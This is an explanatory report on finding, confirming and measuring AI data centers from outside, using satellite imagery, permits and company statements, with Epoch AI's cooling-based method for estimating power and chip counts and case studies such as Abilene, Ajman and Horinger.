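# Detecting data-center construction and operation by satellite and open-source intelligence

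## What does a data center show to the outside, and what does it mean to detect one?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses the specialized computers companies use to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a public database of the largest ones, counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or operator, and contain AI chips. These chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The biggest sites draw as much electricity as a large city and cost tens of billions of dollars, yet their owners disclose only part of what they are building. Outsiders fill the gaps with open-source intelligence, which means conclusions drawn from material anyone can obtain, such as commercial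 satellite images, permits, company filings, news and trade data.

Several groups want to know what data centers are being built and run. Investors and AI companies want to know whether their own or a rival's project is on schedule, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells them a data-center model that uses satellite images. Grid planners have to find the power, and the Electric Power Research Institute forecasts that data centers will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% now. Residents can check whether a company is following its permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recounts that aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI had been offered permits for 15. Governments that restrict chip exports want to know where the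 chips end up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. States that agreed to limit AI would also need to check compliance. These interests also explain why somebody might hide a site, whether to conceal smuggled chips or a breach of an agreement, to keep information from competitors, or to avoid a permit fight or an attack.

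### The parts of a site

The chips sit in rows of racks inside data halls, which are large and usually flat-roofed buildings. Nvidia's standard AI rack, the NVL72, is a little over 2 meters tall and covers about half a square meter of floor, and its 72 GPUs use more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in a data center without AI hardware commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Engineers pack AI chips this tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, and this density determines much of what is built around the hall.

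Electricity arrives through a substation, where transformers lower the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level the site can distribute. The substation is typically an open gray yard in the United States and often a building in China or the Gulf. Some owners also build a power plant on the site, usually with natural gas turbines, because a grid connection would come too late or supply too little power. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, relies on gas turbines first and adds a growing grid supply afterwards. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that developers of the largest campuses proposed in the first half of 2026 still plan to generate all their power off the grid. Such campuses may not appear in any grid operator's load figures.

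Data centers have backup generators, mostly diesel, because a power failure would otherwise idle chips worth billions of dollars. The plans for one of the data centers Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 generators. Designers often size the row of generators to carry the site's peak load, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

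### Why the cooling plant stands outdoors

A computer does almost no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat. A hall whose equipment draws 100 megawatts (MW) produces about 100 MW of heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the electricity comes in.

In a modern AI hall, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop that runs out of the hall. Two ways of removing heat from that loop are common. A water-cooled chiller, a refrigeration machine that often stands indoors, moves the heat into a second water loop that leads to a cooling tower. The tower is an outdoor unit with large fans that cools the water by evaporating some of it. An air-cooled chiller needs no tower, so the site consumes much less water. Its many small fans pull outside air across its refrigerant coils, so it must stand outdoors.

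An owner cannot easily hide this equipment because of the amount of air or water it needs. Air that warms by 10 °C carries away about 12 kilojoules per cubic meter, so removing 100 MW of heat requires roughly 8,000 cubic meters of air per second. At 5 meters per second, that flow needs 1,600 square meters of opening. Evaporative cooling takes less space, but it would still use about 40 liters of water per second and have to release the vapor. An operator could instead discharge warm water into a river, but US law regulates such discharges because the heat can harm wildlife.

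Most large sites have conspicuous cooling, but Amazon's standard data-center design shows no obvious fans from above and can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less viable as chips grow denser, which is plausible given the quantities above. For now, a search that looks only for fans would miss these sites, even though they give off heat like any other data center.

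### Power, chips and size

IT power is the electricity that the chips, servers, storage and network equipment can draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and other overhead. Epoch AI converts between the two using a multiplier called peak power usage effectiveness. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A typical value is about 1.3, at which a campus with 1,000 MW of facility power has about 770 MW of IT power, so two sources that disagree about a site may be reporting different measures. Both measures describe capacity, and average consumption is usually 60 to 80% of it.

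Megawatts alone do not tell an analyst how much computing a site can do, because chips differ. The usual common measure is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI calculates it as follows:

H100-equivalents = (number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is half of the speed on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity that most training runs do not use.

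One MW of IT power supports roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. Among the leading sites of late 2026, the ratio ranges from about 790 to about 1,240. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents for the site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei uses its own chips, which is about 480 per MW. The ladder below is therefore accurate to about a factor of two in computing capacity.

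| IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 0.13 MW | 100 | One dense rack in an ordinary room with a strong electricity supply |
| 1 MW | 1.3 MW | 1,000 | About ten racks on one floor of an existing building, with a few cooling units on the roof |
| 10 MW | 13 MW | 10,000 | About a hundred racks in a converted warehouse or part of a commercial data center |
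| 100 MW | 130 MW | 100,000 | Purpose-built halls with a substation, rows of generators and a cooling plant |
| 1,000 MW | 1,300 MW | 1,000,000 | A campus of several very large buildings, with multiple substations or a power plant |

Two projects illustrate the larger sizes. Khazna, a data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 MW each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. At Abilene, a single building has about 147 MW of facility power, and the campus, which covers 3.5 square kilometers, is planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts (GW), or 1,200 MW. A load of 1 GW is equivalent to that of around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

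Data centers become harder to detect below a certain size, somewhere between 10 and 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists restricts its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones can fit unnoticed inside existing corporate or industrial buildings.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (the former xAI), had about 946 MW and Abilene about 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Ranked by computing capacity instead, Colossus 2 is first with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, Abilene second with 1.02 million, and New Carlisle third with 818,000. The ranking by power is also uncertain, because Epoch AI expects its estimates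 of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that 80% range is 740 to 1,450 MW.

According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest project under way, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The 96 sites in the database had a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power in late November 2026. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

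### Discovery, confirmation and measurement

People use the word "detect" for three tasks that differ a good deal in difficulty.

Discovery means finding a site that the analyst did not know about. While Epoch AI's researchers were looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites. This counts as discovery, but a modest one, because a tip-off had already led them to a business park full of data centers. A tip-off is information from outside the images about where to look.

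Confirmation means establishing that a suspected site is a data center. For example, news reports had placed Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, without giving an address. The same researchers scanned images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with candidate buildings on it. The buildings' design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. More generally, they look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, since a warehouse or factory rarely has all three. If an ordinary building passes this test, it is a false alarm.

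Measurement means estimating the size of a known site. On one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which comes to 212 MW at the industry standard of 3 gallons per minute for each "ton" of cooling (4,396 watts).

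An analyst who can recognize a data center in satellite images can't necessarily find one from scratch or identify its chips, and some of the disagreement over these images comes from mixing up these tasks. Epoch AI argues that large data centers are hard to hide because their cooling systems are so big. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large sites from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, whom the federation cites as skeptics, argued in late 2024 that analysts can learn little from images about the number and type of chips or the power they use. These claims can all be true, because conspicuous cooling equipment helps an analyst who is already looking at the right place, but the analyst still needs a way to find that place and can't identify the chips by counting fans.

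### The kinds of satellite image

Electro-optical images record reflected sunlight and look like photographs. Radar satellites make images from radio pulses they send down themselves, so they work at night and through cloud. Thermal infrared images record the heat that surfaces give off. For all three types, resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and revisit is how often a satellite or group of satellites can image the same place.

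| Image | Resolution | Revisit | Typical price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electro-optical, public (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | 5 days | Free |
| Electro-optical, commercial | 0.3 to 0.5 m | 1 to 2 days | $8 to $35 per km² |
| Radar, commercial | 0.25 to 1 m | Varies by operator; cloud and darkness cause no gaps | $450 for most archive scenes of one operator; about $700 to $3,700 for a new 5 × 5 km scene |
| Thermal infrared, commercial (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | Daily, according to the seller | No standard list price |

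Minimum orders matter as much as the price per square kilometer. SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) lists the online broker's archive images at 31 to 50 cm for $8 per square kilometer with a minimum of 5, or $40, and new ones for $12 with a minimum of 25, or $300. The dealer LandInfo (2026) charges $32.50 per square kilometer for new 30 cm images from two large operators, Vantor and Airbus. The smallest order costs about $810 from Vantor, which has a minimum of 25 square kilometers, and $3,250 from Airbus, which has a minimum of 100. A journalist can therefore afford to confirm a suspicion about a site, but photographing a country of a million square kilometers once would cost $12 million, even at $12 per square kilometer.

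Revisit figures describe how often a satellite could photograph a place, but the sharpest satellites cannot photograph everywhere they pass. WorldView-1, a Vantor satellite with 50 cm resolution, covers a strip 17.7 km wide and at most 1.3 million square kilometers a day, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. At that rate it would need almost four months of cloudless days to cover the Earth's land once. The European Sentinel-2 satellites image land routinely and anyone can download the result, so a free record of large construction sites builds up without anyone ordering it. Radar satellites can also cover wide areas at coarse resolution. SkyFi lists a new radar scene of 100 × 100 km at 15 m resolution for $1,050, or about 10 cents per square kilometer.

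Sharp thermal satellite images have only just become a commercial product. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 and began selling its images in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). An earlier test satellite worked for six months in 2023. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive said that the company's images can show a vehicle, while the free thermal images from NASA's Landsat can show a building. Data centers are among the intended subjects, and the reseller UP42's page *SatVu* uses a HotSat-2 image of one in Abilene as its example. The page also advertises daily images of any place on Earth, but SatVu has yet to launch most of its planned eight satellites.

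## How much of a data center's construction can be seen in satellite images?

Satellite images can show almost every outdoor step in the construction of a large data center. Free images with 10 m pixels are enough to date the land clearing and the roofs. Seeing the equipment that distinguishes a data center from other big buildings requires commercial images with pixels of about 50 cm, and contractors usually install that equipment late. An analyst who has only the images may therefore watch a large construction project for months before being able to tell what it is.

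### The stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists lists construction stages that an analyst can follow from one image to the next. The table shows the approximate resolution each stage requires.

| Stage | What appears in the image | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Trees or fields give way to bare soil, with new tracks and a perimeter | 10 m |
| Foundations | Level pads, then dark or pale rectangles in the outline of the halls | 10 m for the outline, about 50 cm for detail |
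| Steel frame | Thin metal lines above the foundation, and their shadows | About 50 cm |
| Roof | A large, even rectangle, often white | 10 m |
| Cladding | Walls close around the frame, which shows mainly in images taken at a slant | About 50 cm |
| Cooling, generators and substation | Rows of boxes beside or on top of the halls, and an electrical yard | About 50 cm; 30 cm or finer to count small fans |
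| Commissioning | Construction machines leave and cars fill the parking lot | About 50 cm |

The image resolution needed depends on the size of the object. A Sentinel-2 pixel covers 100 square meters, so a site of 100,000 square meters fills about 1,000 pixels, but a cooling-tower fan 5.5 meters across fits inside one. At 50 cm per pixel, that fan is 11 pixels wide. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are usually a little under a meter across, which is about two pixels at 50 cm and three at 30 cm. Epoch AI recommends images of 30 cm or finer for counting them, and could count 24 fans on each chiller in a close-up of Abilene. That image came from Vexcel, a company that photographs from aircraft. A government can close its airspace to aircraft but not to satellites.

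Land clearing is easy to see in satellite images, but bare soil doesn't indicate that a data center is being built. *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a Center for Progressive Reform training session for local campaigners, used free Sentinel-2 images of an Amazon project in Richmond County, North Carolina. Trees covered the site in November 2024, and bare soil had replaced many of them a year later. The presenters already knew about the project and had found an outline of the property in a trade magazine, so they didn't have to identify it from the images.

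An analyst can learn more from foundations, which show the size and number of the buildings. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* interprets two black outlines on a plot neighboring the site in Sines, Portugal, as two new buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes earthworks, leveled pads and the beginnings of structures at a campus for OpenAI in Santa Teresa in June 2026. The buildings had no finished roofs or working cooling, which fits the projected completion in 2028. The Federation of American Scientists suggests, as an untested possibility, that an image taken before the roof is finished might show where the rows of racks will go, and so how many there will be.

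Abilene has an unusually detailed public record. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, clearing for the first two of its eight buildings began around May 31, 2024. By June 28, 2025, Building 1 had its chillers and looked nearly finished. An image from September 26 showed many cars parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment were still at work around Building 2. Epoch AI concluded from this image and an announcement by the developer, Crusoe, that Building 1 was fully operational by about then, 16 months after clearing began. The same image showed some of Building 3's chillers, a finished roof on Building 4, five gas turbines in place with five more under construction, and an incomplete 1 GW substation.

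These dates suggest that chillers can give months of warning before a building is fully operational. Building 1 had its chillers at least three months before full operation, and Building 3 had some of its chillers about eight months before its estimated start in May 2026. A substation can appear much earlier, as Abilene's smaller one did in 2022, but many other industrial sites also have substations.

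Satellite images reveal the least about the last stage of construction, because the remaining work is indoors. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete on March 24, 2026, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. On April 22, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which matches only two buildings of 103 MW each. Epoch AI therefore estimated a late-May start of operations for Buildings 3 and 4.

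For sites with less information, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The 150-day assumption can give too early a date. Building 4 had its roof by September 26, 2025, and 150 days later is February 23, 2026, three months before the building's estimated start.

### Recognizing the parts of a site

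The data halls are usually the largest buildings on a site, with pale, reflective roofs that are flat or gently sloping. A warehouse can look much the same from above, but a data hall typically has cooling units and generators along its walls or on its roof. A building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. According to the Federation of American Scientists, even the main hall of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis might not be recognizable without the equipment around it. Offices are much smaller and tend to be near the entrance or the parking lot.

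Cooling towers have a few large fans and stand in rectangular clusters. Air-cooled chillers are smaller, container-like boxes with many small fans in a grid. The Memphis site has both. Analysts need to identify the type correctly because they use the equipment to estimate a site's power.

Backup generators, like chillers, are boxes in long, regular rows close to the halls, so the two are easy to confuse in a blurred image. Generators are narrower and have no visible fans, though they may have visible exhaust stacks. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger. In the images of Memphis, an analyst can identify them by their round exhaust stacks, the square gray filters at their air intakes, and their arrangement in neat rows facing the same direction.

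A substation contains transformers, which look like large boxes, and steel frames and metal conductors, which cast thin shadows across a gray yard. A switchyard has similar frames and conductors but generally no transformers, because it routes electricity without changing the voltage. Transmission lines and towers may be visible leading into either. The last stretch from the substation to the hall often runs underground, so a hall with no visible cable may still be connected.

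The substation's construction can also help check the schedule. Vantor, a satellite operator that sells this kind of monitoring, gives an example in *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026). Its images of a campus south of Paris, where work began in 2022, track the construction of a new 225-kilovolt substation and the two data-center buildings it will supply.

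These descriptions come mostly from American sites. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, engineers may put the substation indoors to control its temperature. Gas-insulated equipment, which is more compact, can also go indoors, and elsewhere owners enclose transformers to reduce noise. An analyst who expects an open gray yard could overlook an enclosed substation or mistake it for a small warehouse, though Epoch AI notes that cables still come out of enclosed substations in China.

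### Khazna's data center in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well satellite images can be used to check a company's claims. It compared Khazna's statements about its planned 100 MW site in the UAE emirate of Ajman with free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2.

An image from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards with white storage units. Khazna had not yet announced the location, and a housing development was under construction next door, so an analyst without a tip-off would have had little reason to suspect a data center. Khazna announced the project in mid-October and said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14 supports this, showing a perimeter and a dark line of disturbed soil inside it. The line's purpose was unclear at 10 m resolution, but a sharper image a month later showed the beginnings of a paved road.

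Khazna's next statement was less accurate. On April 21, 2025, it said that the steel structures were complete, and both the trade magazine Gulf Construction and Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* repeated this. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground in the east. Images from May 28 and June 10 show pale material, probably concrete slabs, covering a black base layer. Thin metal supports went up on the foundation over the summer and were only nearing completion on August 22, when part of the eastern end still had no steel.

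The April image alone would not disprove Khazna's statement, because it was taken 18 days earlier. The August image is stronger evidence, since steel that was complete in April could not still be going up four months later. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," as the federation acknowledges, but the statement would have misled anyone who took the term in its ordinary sense.

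The opening date moved as well. In the October 2024 announcement, published by the business news site Zawya, Khazna expected the data center to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase." Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed Ajman as due in December 2026 when Epoch AI updated the page in mid-November of that year. December 2026 is 26 months after the announcement, within the 18 to 30 months that the Federation of American Scientists gives for most data centers from concept to commissioning. An analyst who knew that range could have doubted the original date without images, but would have needed them to see how far the work had progressed.

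According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, the Financial Times used satellite analysis by the company SynMax to identify American projects that were likely to miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months. The companies involved denied that they were behind schedule. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the images don't show how quickly indoor work is going, and SynMax also sells its forecasts. But a building that still had no roof three months before its deadline would be strong evidence of a delay.

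Many announced projects have no visible construction. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) reports that nearly 600 US projects, totaling more than 30 GW, were announced as coming online in 2026. SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, to do so.

### Build times and the number of usable images

Published build times differ partly because they use different start and end points. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), reporting on an analysis by the data firm Sightline Climate, gives 12 to 18 months as typical. The 16 months for Building 1 at Abilene fall in that range. Epoch AI found in 2025 that whole campuses take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power, a range that includes projections for unfinished sites.

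The lower end of this range is xAI's projection of 12 months for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of clearing to February 28, 2025 and lists 946 MW of IT power in its August 2026 update, about 17 months later. xAI built next to an existing building, so a project on empty land might take longer.

Large size no longer seems to slow construction much. SynMax made weekly checks of 138 US projects due online in 2025 and found that large campuses often finished as quickly as smaller facilities. Median build times were about five months shorter than in its earlier data. To build even faster, Meta put computers in fabric structures that the industry calls tents. At one site, the first structures went up eight weeks after land clearing.

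The number of useful images depends on the build time, the satellite's revisit and the cloud cover:

Clear images = (days of construction ÷ days between images) × (1 − share of images lost to cloud)

Sentinel-2 passes every five days. Building 1 at Abilene took 483 days to build, which allows about 97 passes. If clouds obscure 70% of them, 29 clear images remain, or one every 17 days on average.

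| Build time | Passes | Clear images at 30% cloud | At 70% cloud | At 90% cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 73 | 51 | 22 | 7 |
| 16 months | 97 | 68 | 29 | 10 |
| 3.6 years | 263 | 184 | 79 | 26 |

Epoch AI expects a low-resolution image about every three days, weather permitting, which would raise these numbers by about two-thirds. Even with one pass every five days, there would be enough clear images to show that large buildings went up, except perhaps in the cloudiest regions. In Meta's eight weeks there would be 11 passes, and about three would be clear at 70% cloud cover.

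An average can hide long gaps between clear images, however, because cloud cover is seasonal. During a four-month rainy season with 95% cloud, Sentinel-2 would make 24 passes and get about one clear image. If the passes were independent, the probability of getting no clear image would be 29%. In practice it would be higher, because cloudy days tend to follow one another. Partly clear images can help, because software can combine their clear parts into one picture.

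Construction may appear in archived images that nobody has examined, so the free archives are most useful for reconstructing the history of a known site.

### Radar in cloudy regions

Radar can fill the gaps that clouds leave in the optical record. Steel frames and the corners of buildings send strong echoes back to the satellite, while smooth, level ground reflects most of the pulse away and looks dark. The change from a cleared pad to a steel frame should therefore stand out.

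The Space Review's *Seeing through the storm* compares optical and radar images of Intel's Ohio One project, a chip factory under construction. Clouds cover part of the optical image, but the radar image shows the layout of the structures underneath. The comparison comes from EOS Data Analytics, which sells satellite analysis, so it probably shows radar at its best. The site is also a chip factory rather than a data center, although both involve large steel-framed buildings and months of earthworks. The same article describes one-meter radar images of the port of Fujairah in the UAE that show the layout of the terminal and the ships as clearly at midnight as at noon.

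Following a known site by radar is affordable. At the prices in the previous section, one new 5 × 5 km scene each month for 16 months would cost about $11,000 to $59,000, and weather would not spoil any of the images. Radar is less useful for confirming what a building is, because the images are grainy, lack natural color, and make small fans hard to pick out. An analyst might use radar to follow the frame and roof through a rainy season, then buy one sharp optical image on the first clear day after the equipment arrives.

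### What the images leave out

Once the roof is on, an optical or radar image can't show the racks, the chips or any indoor chillers. The owner can also leave a finished hall empty, so even a complete row of cooling units shows only what the building could support. It also doesn't identify the company that will use the computers.

Outdoor equipment varies between companies, and even experienced analysts can misidentify it. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which led to an unrealistically high estimate of the building's power. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans, so analysts could underestimate their power instead. A checklist based on one company's buildings may fail on another's, and someone hiding a site could choose the least recognizable design.

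Equipment near a hall may also belong to somebody else. For example, the local utility runs a power station just northwest of the Ajman site, and an analyst could wrongly count it as part of the data center. In Memphis, the local utility had published a Google Earth image marking two substations that serve xAI, so analysts could identify those two with confidence. Equipment that does serve a data center may also be far from its halls. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, which a close-up of the halls would not show.

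Finally, recent sharp images cost money. Google Earth offers sharp images for free, but the user can't choose the date. Public trackers can lack recent sharp images even of well-known sites. In mid-November 2026, the latest high-resolution image in Epoch AI's entry for the OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi was a year old. The entry still projected that the first two buildings would be operational on December 1, 2026, largely because in November 2025 they were three to six months behind Ajman but going up faster.

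## How are power and computing capacity estimated from outside a site?

A data center's cooling plant has to match its power supply, so an analyst who can see the plant can estimate the site's power, and from that its computing capacity and cost. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, gave this reason in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* for the organization's focus on cooling. SemiAnalysis keeps its model private, so Epoch AI's published method is the main one that outsiders can check. It is used to measure sites that an analyst has already found and confirmed.

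### Counting and measuring the fans

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment, because Epoch AI uses one formula for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. Epoch AI fitted both formulas to the specifications of hundreds of products and found that a unit's cooling capacity is closely related to its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. For an air-cooled chiller, the main input is the number of fans.

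The tower formula gives an estimated 210.5 MW of cooling for the Google building in Omaha, which has seven towers with 14 fans in total, or about 15 MW per fan. A fan 5.5 meters across has an area of about 24 square meters, so it removes about 630 kilowatts per square meter. If the air leaves at 10 meters per second, which is plausible for a fan of this kind, each cubic meter has to carry about 63 kilojoules. Dry air that warms by 10 °C carries only a fifth of that, and water vapor carries most of the rest.

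The method's main weakness is that an image shows the area of a fan but not the speed of the air. Fans also vary in size. AMCA (2025), a trade association for fan makers, gives 0.9 meters as the standard diameter in commercial cooling units but reports that data centers increasingly use fans of 1.5 meters or more. A 1.5-meter fan has 2.8 times the area of a 0.9-meter fan, so an analyst who counted fans without checking their size could be badly wrong.

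Measuring the diameter works better for large fans. At 30 cm per pixel, an error of one pixel changes the calculated area of a 5.5-meter fan by about 11%. The same error changes the area of a 0.9-meter fan by more than half, so it makes sense to count the small fans on a chiller and get the other details from product specifications.

Manufacturers' figures show roughly how many chillers a site needs. Johnson Controls advertises an air-cooled chiller with up to 3.5 MW of cooling. A hall that produces 100 MW of heat would need at least 29 of these around it.

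### From cooling to power

Epoch AI converts the result to power with two formulas:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from the power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant has to remove along with heat from the computers. It should be smaller than the power usage effectiveness, which also counts the electricity the cooling plant uses. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, cooling takes 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers. At a site whose facility power is 1.3 times its IT power, the remaining 20 to 40% would put the cooling overhead at roughly 1.06 to 1.12. With an overhead of 1.1, 100 MW of cooling at that site would correspond to 91 MW of IT power and 118 MW of facility power.

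When a company reveals the number and type of chips it has installed, Epoch AI calculates IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but can seldom use it.

### From power to chips and cost: Horinger

Epoch AI, for example, divides Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia into three zones and found cooling dense enough for AI in the West and South zones but not in the North Zone. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus has up to 286 MW of IT power capacity for AI. They also cite Huawei documents that describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

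According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the 286 MW cooling estimate covers four buildings, three of which are already operating. Epoch AI checked it against estimates based on the substation (304 MW, 6% higher) and the backup generators (230 MW, 20% lower). This is good agreement for three such different kinds of equipment.

The table follows the calculation from there.

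| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power that the cooling could support | Four buildings | 286 MW |
| Allowance for empty racks | 286 MW × about 0.76 | 216 MW |
| Buildings already operating | 216 MW − 46 MW for Building 2 | 170 MW |
| Number of chips | 170 MW ÷ about 1,500 watts per chip | 113,000 |
| Computing capacity | 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 81,000 H100-equivalents |
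| Capital cost | 170 MW × $38 million per MW | About $6.5 billion |

Several of these steps depend on information that isn't in the images. The 76% is the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger New Area, and Huawei's share could differ. If all of Huawei's racks were in use, the three buildings would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

The number of chips comes from another formula:

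Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads account for the processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines them into a single factor of 1.74. The table's figure of 1,500 watts per chip is inferred from the published totals, and dividing it by 1.74 leaves about 860 watts for the chip itself.

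Epoch AI inferred the types of chip from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. Xataka reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. By Huawei's own figures, a 910C has 76% of the performance of an H100, so the 910Cs account for almost all of the 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The cost estimate is the crudest. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per GW of IT power at every site, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, land and utility connections. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes the Galaxy campus, also in Inner Mongolia, where SemiAnalysis estimated that the first 120 MW cost a fifth as much as comparable US projects. If that ratio excludes the chips and also applies to Horinger, Huawei's site would have cost about $4.8 billion.

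### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that actual cooling capacity can range from half to twice what the model predicts. When 404 Media quoted the methodology in 2025, Epoch AI attributed this range to the choice of fan speed. It now refers to the "operating point," which would also cover conditions such as air and water temperature.

Counting more units doesn't reduce this error, because a building usually has rows of identical ones. If the model is 30% too high for one chiller, it is 30% too high for the whole row.

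Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity. Elsewhere it had to compare the model's predictions with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. It had also tuned the model using the reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement at new sites would be. The most useful guide is probably Epoch AI's 80% range, a factor of 1.4 either way, or 71 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW.

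Spare equipment can make an estimate too high. Trane's *1 GW AI Factory Reference Design* recommends running the redundant chillers along with the others, so that each provides 730 tons of cooling instead of its maximum of 850. An analyst who assumed the maximum for every unit would overestimate the cooling in use by 16%.

The discrepancy is larger at Omaha. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, but the methodology calculates 210.5 MW of cooling for one building at the site. Ordinary cooling overhead can't explain a factor of 2.7. Google may have installed many spare towers, or the figures may refer to different buildings, but Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference in either document. The close match with the permit is therefore good evidence that the model can calculate cooling capacity from fans, but it doesn't confirm the building's IT power.

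Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a much bigger error. A mix-up over the condensers at Fairwater led Epoch AI to estimate 1.5 GW, which was clearly too high for the building, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans to count, so an analyst has to use generators, permits or company statements instead. The Galaxy campus has no conventional central chiller plant because its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share a single water loop. The heat must still leave the site, but an analyst might need a new formula for the equipment that releases it.

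Combining several kinds of evidence is the best protection against these problems. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Few sites outside the United States have records this good.

### Testing the method on Colossus

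xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis allows a comparison with the local utility's figures. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment gave about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW.

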